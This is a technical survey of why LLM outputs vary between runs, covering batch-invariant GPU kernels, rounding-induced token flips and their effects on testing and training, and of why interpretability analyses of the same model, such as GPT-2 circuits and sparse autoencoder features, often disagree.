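A calculation is *batch-invariant* if a request gets the same result whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the relevant *kernels*, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, so that they always add in the same order. Attention was the hardest case, because its sums run over all the earlier text. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four equal pieces or some other number, depending on how many cores are free. The new kernel always splits them into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232.

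### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The lab got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, which ended just before Feynman's place of birth. From the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". The 992 later split into different versions. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

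The new kernels were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, one GPU took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. The slowdown has since shrunk. LMSYS reported an average of about 34% later the same month. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a much larger model, describes the overhead of its own batch-invariant kernels as minimal. *Detent* (2026) claims close to normal speed for a system that takes such kernels as given and stops the batch from affecting which of them the program selects.

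Operators can also reduce the problem by storing numbers more precisely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always taking the highest-scoring token. Answer length varied considerably between combinations in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Using 32 bits per number made the results much more consistent but doubled the memory each number needed.

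### How one token separates two texts

An invented example shows how such a small error can change a whole answer. Someone asks a model to recommend a pet for a small flat, and the model has so far written "You could get a". The score of each possible next word is the sum of three numbers, and the computer keeps three digits. The numbers are 12.3, 0.234 and 0.234 for "cat", and 13.0, −0.14 and −0.14 for "hamster".

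| Order of addition | "cat" | "hamster" | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| From left to right | 12.7 | 12.8 | hamster |
| The two small numbers first | 12.8 | 12.7 | cat |

Without rounding, "cat" would win by 12.768 to 12.72. If the server adds from left to right when it is busy and starts with the small numbers when it is quiet, the same prompt will produce an answer about cages and exercise wheels at busy times and one about litter trays at quiet times.

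Rounding directly changed only one word here. After that word, the answers differ mostly because the model is continuing two different texts, and it would continue them differently even on a computer that made no rounding errors.

Bfloat16 isn't much more precise than three-digit rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports that in one small model, rounding changed the gap between the two highest scores in steps of 0.0625.

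Such a difference matters more when the model can act. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-service program where the model's output determines whether the program looks up an order, issues a refund or passes the case to a person. One changed token could lead to a different action, and the program's later steps would start from a different situation. Batch-invariant kernels cannot make such a program fully repeatable, because the order database may have changed between runs.

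### How large the numerical variation is

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured variation in token probabilities, which can change even when the text stays the same. They ran four open models on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei chip, repeating each test 50 times with other questions in the same batch. They recorded the ten most probable tokens at each step and stopped comparing once the texts diverged.

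About 90% of these probabilities hardly moved, while about 1% varied by as much as 5 percentage points. Only probabilities between roughly 10% and 90% varied substantially, although the underlying logits varied by similar amounts across the whole range. This is because the same change in logits changes a probability less when it is close to 0% or 100%. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of one of them is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its lead over the other in logits. If rounding raises d by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.1%.

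Numerical variation also affects answers at higher temperatures. If a token's share of the range from 0 to 1 grows from 50% to 52.5%, the same random number may select a different token, so fixing the seed alone does not make a sampled answer repeatable on a busy server.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted how often rounding changes a model's highest-scoring token. They ran the same texts through a model with half a billion weights, both alone and in batches of 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 positions. In a 16-bit format more precise than bfloat16, the top token changed at 62 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions overall. When they ran each text alone a second time, nothing changed.

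Even a low rate of changes per token affects many answers. A later test with bfloat16 produced 197 changes in about 30,000 tokens, or about 0.66%. If changes occur independently, an answer of 119 tokens, the average length in that test, has about a 54% chance of containing at least one. In the test, 53.8% of answers diverged.

For a given batch size and text length, the GPU follows the same steps and makes the same errors every time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, probably because the software added in the same order for all three. With texts of 512 tokens, batching changed nothing at any batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, it changed the gap between the two best scores at about 54% of positions for batches of 8 and 16, and at none for batches of 32. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the system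 is always repeatable.

Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that variation grew steadily with batch size. They kept the batch size fixed within each test and changed the other questions in the batch, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a batch with a single request. The two studies may therefore have measured different effects.

### Training a model to have fewer near-ties

Since only near-ties can flip, developers could also try to train a model to have fewer of them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the training loss,

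max(0, m − (highest logit − second-highest logit)),

which is zero whenever the gap is at least m. They set m at twice the size of an unusually large rounding error, since rounding could lower the best score and raise its rival at the same time.

They trained the half-billion-weight model on school maths problems with and without this penalty. The penalty reduced the number of flips by 35% and cut the share of diverging answers from 53.8% to 38.1%. But the share of problems the model solved also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips occurred at gaps no smaller than before, so the method makes flips rarer but doesn't rule them out. The penalty didn't help on programming tasks, and they trained only models of up to about half a billion weights.

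Batch-invariant kernels don't change the weights, whereas this training produces a different model. The drop in accuracy is a reason to prefer the kernels, especially now that they cause less of a slowdown than before. There may be good reason for a model to give two words similar probabilities, but the penalty pushes it to strongly favor one, whether or not that word is right.

### What repeatability adds

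Thinking Machines Lab fully explained why the 1,000 answers about Feynman differed by learning how the server adds numbers, without examining any attention heads. The experiment revealed nothing new about how the model recalls where Feynman was born, or why its scores for "Queens" and "New York City" were so close. (Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.) A reader learns no more about the computation behind an answer from seeing it 1,000 times than from seeing it once.

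The new kernels don't make the chosen answer more accurate either. They always add numbers in the same order, but this still produces rounding errors. In the pet example, a server that always added from left to right would recommend a hamster every time, although exact arithmetic favours the cat.

The variation was also a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. Ratios such as 992 to 8 reflect how often the server added numbers in each order. Rounding can only reverse a near-tie, so the model probably gave the two continuations similar probabilities, and random sampling from those probabilities might have produced "New York City" in hundreds of the answers. A better way to measure a model's uncertainty is to look at its probabilities or sample from them deliberately.

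Repeatability is still useful in research and engineering. A programmer can't easily fix a fault that disappears when the program runs again, and *DeepSeek-V4* lists debugging among the main reasons for its kernels. Repeatability also makes experiments on a model's internal parts more reliable. If a researcher switches off an attention head and a score moves by 0.06, rounding alone could have caused the change unless both runs added their numbers in the same order.

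Training can benefit too. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. Developers often use one program to write the answers quickly and another to update the weights, and rounding differences lead them to assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on maths problems this way, its performance collapsed partway through unless the lab corrected for the mismatch. Training went smoothly without a correction when the lab made both programs compute exactly the same probabilities.

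Outsiders can use repeatability to check a company's claims. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that several open models gave exactly the same probabilities in repeated runs, even with texts of about 120,000 tokens. An auditor with the right model and records could then rerun a request to check whether the server had performed the computation its operator described. This would give the auditor something close to Creel's run transparency without requiring them to understand the model.

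### Whether a single answer hides what a model can do

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to running language models deterministically by default. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and they think its abilities lie in that whole distribution. If people see only one answer per prompt, they will misjudge what the model can do and how it might fail.

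Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals. *Bitwise determinism* means getting identical output every time. *Distributional reproducibility* means each possible answer keeps the same frequency, whatever the hardware or batch. *Semantic stability* means the meaning stays the same even if the wording changes. They accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging and reinforcement learning, but think developers should normally aim for the other two.

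The case for drawing many answers at random is strongest for safety tests. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its answers to some prompt. If the tester always takes the highest-scoring token, every run produces the same answer, which will probably be harmless. With 300 randomly drawn answers, the tester has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. If a million people send that prompt to a service that draws tokens at random, about 10,000 will get dangerous instructions.

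Joshi and colleagues also tested whether a single answer understates a model's ability. In one experiment, open models judged the sentiment and sarcasm of reviews and online comments. They compared each model's single answer at temperature zero with the majority verdict of 16 answers drawn at a temperature of about 0.7. For most models, the majority was right more often, by 8 to 22 percentage points. LLaMA-3 70B, the strongest model they describe in detail, gained less, about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm.

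This comparison doesn't show that randomness itself helps, because it replaces the highest-scoring tokens with random ones and also replaces one answer with a vote among 16. If each random answer has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote among nine answers will be right about 73% of the time, so the vote alone adds 13 points. A fairer test would also report how often a single random answer is right. The vote also reduces variation, since it selects the most common answer.

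A more basic problem is that Joshi and colleagues' experiments treat taking the highest-scoring token as the same thing as using batch-invariant kernels, even though their paper starts by separating deliberate from numerical variation. The kernels only fix the order of addition, and they work at any temperature. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for a widely used serving program, demonstrates them at a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* recommends seeds when developers need answers that are both diverse and reproducible. An operator could generate 16 different answers from 16 seeds, take a vote, and get the same answers and the same result the next day.

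Some of the evidence is also hard to rely on. The paper labels one of its main charts "Placeholder". For another model, it gives a robustness range of 0.89 to 0.96 but lists 0.80 and 0.86 as values within it. The gains from voting are plausible, since other researchers have also found that voting helps with reasoning problems, but the exact figures need checking.

Joshi and colleagues are right that one answer is weak evidence about a distribution. That is a reason to test a model with more than one answer per prompt, but not a reason to give up repeatable tests. Repeatable sampling also helps achieve their goal of distributional reproducibility, because it removes the changes in probability that Fu and colleagues measured.

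One run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token, so sampling is needed only for longer answers, where there are far too many possible texts to list. This matters most for reasoning models, which write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to understand what influences such a model's decisions. They keep the text up to a chosen point and have the model write the rest many times. If the model writes a reason for its decision, researchers can compare how often it reaches that decision with and without that reason in the text. In decision-making tasks, they found that inserting sentences the model hadn't written had small and unstable effects compared with choosing among continuations it had written.

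Removing a step can also mislead, because the model may write the same step again later. A researcher who looked at only one continuation might conclude that the step didn't matter, when the model had restored it.

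## One network analysed many times: when explanations of the same model disagree

A researcher can avoid most of the variation described in the last two sections by downloading one set of weights, keeping the batch size fixed and reading the logits directly, but the analysis can still vary. GPT-2 small is a good test case because several teams have studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call the task *indirect object identification* because the missing word, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave".

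### The circuit published in 2022

A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does much the same with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

1. *Duplicate-token heads* work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record its position.
2. *Induction heads* detect the same repetition by another route, with the help of *previous-token heads*. They attend to "went", the token after the first "John".
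3. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) work at the final "to". They collect this information from the second "John" and steer later heads away from that name.
4. Three *name-mover heads* then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The other two groups consist of two heads that work against the right answer and eight backup heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name-movers, the backup heads compensated so well that the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%.

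They tested several of these roles separately. To check that the name-movers copy names, they calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads rely more on the position of the first "John" than on the name itself. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with activity from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using activity from sentences with a different name in the same position did less than 8% as much.

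They then tested the whole circuit. With every head outside it replaced by its average activity, the gap between the two names was 3.10 logits, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. They also tested whether the circuit was *complete*, meaning that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both about equally. This held when they removed random heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the set of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model differ most, the difference reached 3.09 logits, almost as large as the original gap. So the model has ways of finding "Mary" that the circuit leaves out.

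The 2022 study already contained two circuits for the same behaviour, and which one ranked higher depended on the test. The simpler circuit, with about half the heads, came within 0.1 logits of the full model. It was the better explanation by faithfulness alone, but it did worse when the researchers removed whole groups of heads.

The account did lead to a successful prediction, that repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause the model to make more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the insertion. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

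The model's measured accuracy on the task also differs between papers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for GPT-2 small, compared with Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, probably because the 2026 paper also counts an answer as wrong when the model ranks a word such as "the" above both names.

### How many explanations fit one tiny network

An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence and the criteria rule out all its rivals. Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 10. The numbers could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, and measuring the total more precisely won't show which pair is right. If explanations of networks have this problem, collecting more data of the same kind won't help either.

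Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for conflicting explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or. They analysed it in two ways that match common research methods.

They first removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed exclusive-or without error. For each circuit, they then listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates, which gave an average of 535.8 readings per circuit and 45,543 in total.

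A neuron can be read as more than one logic gate because its activity comes in degrees, while a gate is either on or off. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. If an analyst counts any output above 0.25 as "on", the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1. If the threshold is 0.75, it detects whether both are. Méloux and colleagues accepted a neuron's reading only if it fitted the readings of the neurons feeding into that neuron, but many readings passed.

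Their other method started from an algorithm, such as "at least one, but not both" for exclusive-or, and searched for neurons that might hold its intermediate results. To test a candidate set of neurons, they replaced its values with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried two algorithms for exclusive-or. Both passed perfectly, and together they could be matched to the network in 159 different ways.

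As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

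These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count separately even if their only difference is an extra connection that does nothing, and some of the ambiguity comes from treating graded activity as either on or off. The neuron in the example counts the ones among its inputs, so nobody needs to choose between "at least one" and "both". It is harder to explain away two different algorithms passing the same causal test perfectly. An ablation could distinguish the two three-unit networks in an earlier section because there were only two candidates. Méloux and colleagues considered every candidate of a certain kind, and many of them passed the usual tests. Preferring the simplest didn't narrow them down to one either.

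### Scores that change with the examples

GPT-2 small has too many possible circuits to try them all, so automatic methods score each connection and keep the highest-scoring ones. An exact score requires a patching experiment, which replaces what the connection carries with what it would carry for an altered sentence. Because a model has tens of thousands of connections, most researchers use a shortcut called *edge attribution patching*, which multiplies the change in what the connection carries by the output's sensitivity to that connection. If the output rises by 0.2 per unit of activity and the activity changes by 3 units, the estimated effect is 0.6. This estimate is correct only if the sensitivity stays constant as the activity changes.

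In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) calculated exact scores for every connection in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's score across sentences was typically about half its average score. With the shortcut, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

Repeating the experiment on the same pair of sentences gives the same score, so the variation in the exact scores reflects real differences in how much a connection matters from one sentence to another. This becomes a problem when researchers average the scores and apply a cut-off, because a small change in an average can then move a connection in or out of the circuit.

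To see how much this matters, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole procedure on each. They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Over three models and three tasks, the index averaged 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections with that index share about 72. The index was higher, about 0.79 to 0.80, when they generated fresh sentences or paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8 under random redrawing.

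Changing the method's settings had a greater effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a newer and larger model from Meta, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections for completing a date range with a later year. Another gave a circuit of 10, and the two had only three connections in common. For the sentences about Mary and John, circuits of six and nine connections shared just one.

However, every circuit they found in that model for Mary and John disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the sentences. Bad explanations can easily differ even if good ones would agree. The circuits for years are better evidence, since most of them disagreed with the model only about 20% of the time. Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability, some of which might disappear with more examples or better estimates, from a lack of identifiability, which would remain with unlimited data.

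### Conclusions that change with defensible choices

Two circuits that share few connections can still lead a reader to the same conclusion, for instance that a model finds the name in its last layers. Mahale (2026) therefore compared conclusions in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would submit the same description.

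The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again the Mary and John task. Mahale varied seven choices, including the discovery method, how parts were switched off, the measure of success and the sample of prompts. All the options came from published software, and Mahale publicly committed to the plan before running the main analysis. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A simple program turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is small or widely distributed.

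The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common one, from 41.1% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a company should submit such a statement only if a large share of the defensible analyses agree on it. The most common statement fell far short of even the most lenient threshold in the study, 80%.

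| What the analysts agree on beforehand | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| How to switch parts off | 70.1% |
| The measure of success | 59.4% |
| The circuit's size, with statements that mention only the layers | 27.1% |

Chance has almost no effect on these figures. The random seed only selected the prompts, and fixing it barely helped while everything else still varied.

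Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement, and some of that may not be a real conflict. A small circuit keeps only the strongest connections. According to Wang and colleagues, the heads that write the name to the output are in the late layers, while detection of the repeated name starts earlier. An analyst using a strict cut-off could therefore report late layers and one using a loose cut-off could report early layers, though both could be describing the same computation. Size doesn't explain the disagreement in the last row of the table, where the circuits are equally large. But random circuits of equal size would have disagreed even more often, so the methods don't select connections at random.

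The study covers one model and one task. More than half of the analyses produced no circuit, and the rest used one measure of success far more often than Mahale had planned. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections. The smallest circuits chose the right name, "Mary" or "John", about 51% of the time, about as often as guessing would. An auditor would probably reject those circuits without comparing them with anything.

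### One mechanism or several?

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits that look different can perform the same computation. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers made separate sets of prompts from common and rare words and searched for a circuit three times for each set, which produced 75 circuits.

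Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most sets were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits, so the differences between circuits for rare and common words don't necessarily mean that the model copies rare words in a special way. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits more or less arbitrarily.

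A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would detect a difference that existed. To check this, the researchers trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different parts for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. On the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

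They also found a flaw in a common test of circuits. If a circuit includes one connection from an attention head, the test leaves all of that head's outgoing connections working. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so part of a circuit's reported success can come from connections outside it.

Mahale's results seem to contradict the idea that such circuits are interchangeable, but they are limited evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms. Using measures from Makou and colleagues, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits were right on the same sentences. The pairs agreed 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, so agreement was barely above chance. However, the smallest circuits hardly did the task, and the largest were right about 95% of the time, so kappa for the largest only shows whether their few errors fell on the same sentences. Mahale also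 used a different search method, from the family that estimates scores from sensitivities. When Makou and colleagues tried a method from that family on their larger models, it recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while the slower method they chose recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size.

Rai, Geva and Yao's conclusion in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) is harder to reconcile with a single mechanism. They first built a dataset that mixed two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object was in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the circuit's information removed.

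| Circuit found with | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| A mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture did well on both tasks. It consisted almost entirely of connections from the two separate circuits, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

They then tested whether a single task can contain a similar hidden mixture. They wrote several versions of each task, for example with two or three people instead of always two, or with single letters in place of names, and checked whether a circuit found with one version also explained another. In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit explained the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in seven neither did. Seven of the 136 pairs used sentences like the one about Mary and John in GPT-2 small,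 and none of these worked in both directions.

These results conflict less than the titles suggest. One of Rai and colleagues' tasks, completing a repeated sequence, was much like Makou and colleagues' copying task, and on that task all nine pairs worked in both directions. Makou and colleagues changed only the words in the sequence, while Rai and colleagues often changed the structure of the problem. A model may well copy all words in the same way but handle a problem with three people differently from one with two.

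Both teams' results also show that overlap between circuits is a poor guide. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs in which each circuit worked on the other's examples and 0.55 for pairs in which only one did. It fell only slightly, to 0.45, when neither did. Testing each circuit on the other's examples was much more informative.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples first, then searching for a separate circuit for each group. They grouped examples by which connections scored highest for each example. For the seven pairs where neither circuit explained the other version, this mostly separated the versions, and in four pairs there was a clear division between the examples that each circuit explained. Random groups produced a division in two of the seven pairs. In the other 129 pairs, grouping by connection scores was not consistently better than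 random grouping.

### What a stability guarantee covers

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical guarantee against one kind of instability. Their method runs an existing search many times, each time deleting most of the examples at random. It puts a part of the network in the final circuit if nearly every run includes it, leaves it out if nearly every run excludes it, and otherwise makes no decision.

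Suppose each run deletes each example with probability 0.9, and a part needs to appear in more than 95% of runs. Now someone changes five examples in the dataset. All five disappear from a given run with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the change then makes no difference to that run. At worst, the change affects the remaining 41% of runs. The part would still appear in more than 54%, so a majority would still include it. In general, with deletion probability p and threshold τ, the guarantee covers r changes as long as

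p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ.

In this example the guarantee covers five changes but not six. It also holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence, because the method can only estimate how often a part appears.

On language tasks, including the one about Mary and John, leaving out the uncertain parts also gave the certified circuits up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, and they were at least as accurate. In an image network, the certified circuit for "African crocodile" kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out one that responds to birds, presumably because birds appear in only some photographs of crocodiles.

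The guarantee covers only changes to the examples. An analyst who chose another measure of success could still get a different circuit, and in Mahale's study that choice mattered far more than the choice of prompts. A stable circuit can also be incorrect. For example, a dataset that is half addition and half boxes might well give a mixed circuit that survives any five changes.

### Sparse autoencoders and their features

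Another limitation of circuits made of attention heads and connections is that one head may do several jobs. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a model's activity into smaller pieces that might be easier to understand. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) helped establish the method for language models.

Let x be the list of activations at some point in the model. The autoencoder first converts x into a longer list z, with one number for each feature in its dictionary, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

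z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b.

Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, and z records how strongly each feature is active. A common training objective is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|).

The first term measures the error in rebuilding x. The rest penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active features. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses TopK to study a transformer trained on brain recordings.

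Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activity exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. The choice of features therefore depends on the penalty as well as on the model.

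Explanations can also disagree because of the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the network's activity can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every text that mentioned Mary also mentioned John, one feature for the pair would reconstruct the activity as well as a separate feature for each.

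In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activity from the same model, changing only the random seed for the autoencoder's starting weights. When an autoencoder with about 131,000 features was trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred with another seed. Features also differed between seeds across three language models and several kinds of autoencoder. Autoencoders trained with the activity penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, rather than a complete list of the features the model really uses.

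Dictionaries with different features can reconstruct the same activity equally well, so accurate reconstruction doesn't resolve the disagreement between them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg gave a more optimistic account. They assume that a model builds its activity from a large set of basic features, only a few of which are active for any given text. They prove that if the texts combine these features in enough different ways, the description is essentially unique. Any smaller set of features that still describes the activity exactly must use at least twice as many features for some texts.

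They compare this to inventing words. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day could coin one word for the two together, but to describe a tree in a field would need that word plus another meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better once the scenes vary.

The theory predicts that a small dictionary will contain the most common basic features, and that larger ones will keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for tasks such as search.

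| What the researchers compared | Features that matched |
|---|---|
| Two seeds, same data, about 131,000 features each (Paulo and Belrose) | 30% |
| A dictionary of about 4,000 features and all five larger ones (Peng and colleagues) | About 70% |
| Dictionaries trained on different collections of text (Peng and colleagues) | 26% to 59% |

For dictionaries trained on different texts, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation usually found no matches, and at best matched 15%. Peng and colleagues also predicted that if a broad feature splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, the broad feature should return in a still larger dictionary. They found examples of this in features for word beginnings, places and species.

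The match rates in the table may be compatible. A feature in a small dictionary is probably common, and common features should be easier to find again. Most of the 131,000 features in a large dictionary are presumably rare. But under Peng and colleagues' theory, two ideal dictionaries of the same size trained on the same data should contain the same features, so the 70% that Paulo and Belrose couldn't match still need an explanation. Imperfect training or the wrong level of sparsity might be responsible. Comparing seeds separately for common and rare features, in one model, would help to show whether rarity explains the different match rates.

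### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often judge features by whether people can interpret them. To do this for thousands of features, they show a language model some texts that activate a feature, ask it to write a description, and test whether the description predicts which other texts will activate the feature.

Such a score should be lower for a network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual scores don't distinguish trained networks from random ones. One likely reason is that a random network still receives different numbers for different tokens. A feature that is active whenever the text contains "Mary" is easy to describe in either network, but it comes from the input and doesn't help explain how a trained model finds the indirect object.

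Neuroscientists had a similar warning in 2009, when a group put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The scans appeared to show brain activity because the group had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. Méloux and colleagues use the term "dead salmon" for such false positives in neural network research. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the related question of whether autoencoders do better than random baselines.

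If the features of a random network score highly too, a high score alone is no evidence that a trained network's features describe what training produced, though they may still do so. Researchers also need to show, for example by removing a feature, that it affects the trained model's behaviour as its description predicts.

### When different descriptions can all be right

One reply to these disagreements is that a system can have more than one correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate using positions and speeds, as Lagrange did, or positions and momenta, as Hamilton did. Both formulations give the same motion, and physicists accept both as correct. Researchers partly resolved the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza in this way, by describing them as two versions of one algorithm.

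A more practical version of the reply is that several explanations are acceptable as long as each helps people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues cite a method that may work by activating pathways the model doesn't normally use. Its defenders answered that people can still use it to predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a good answer for an engineer who wants to change what a model does, but not for someone who wants to know how the model normally works.

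The comparison with mechanics sets a high standard. Physicists can convert one formulation into the other with a formula, and both predict the same measurements. Someone who says that two circuits are both right should likewise be able to say how they correspond, and both circuits should predict the same results when a researcher changes something inside the model. Otherwise, people could excuse any disagreement between explanations by saying that both are right.

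Suppose circuits A and B share some connections, and each also has some of its own. A researcher could remove only A's own connections from the full model, only B's, or both sets, and check each time whether the model still outputs "Mary".

| Without A's own | Without B's own | Without either | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The shared connections do the work |
| Works | Works | Fails | A and B contain alternative routes |
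| Fails | Works | Fails | The model needs A's connections but not B's |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model needs both, so each circuit is incomplete |

Based on Makou and colleagues' results, we would expect the first row for copying. There the reply is right, because the differences between the circuits hardly matter. In the second row, each circuit is correct about one route but incomplete by Wang and colleagues' standard, and the better explanation includes both. In the third, the analyst who chose B was wrong about what the model needs. The backup heads in GPT-2 make the test harder to interpret, because if the answer stays the same after a removal, it may come from heads that were idle before. A researcher would have to check whether other heads had changed their activity.

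The same approach works for sparse autoencoders. One dictionary might describe the activity (3, 4) in the example with a single feature, and another with two. If both are right, removing the single feature should have the same effect on the model's answers as removing the other two together, and someone who knows both dictionaries should be able to predict this before running the model. For the 70% of features that Paulo and Belrose couldn't match, a researcher could test whether small combinations of features from the other dictionary have the same effects. If they do, the two dictionaries divide up the same activity differently, but if none do, at least one of the dictionaries has missed something or contains features that the model doesn't use.

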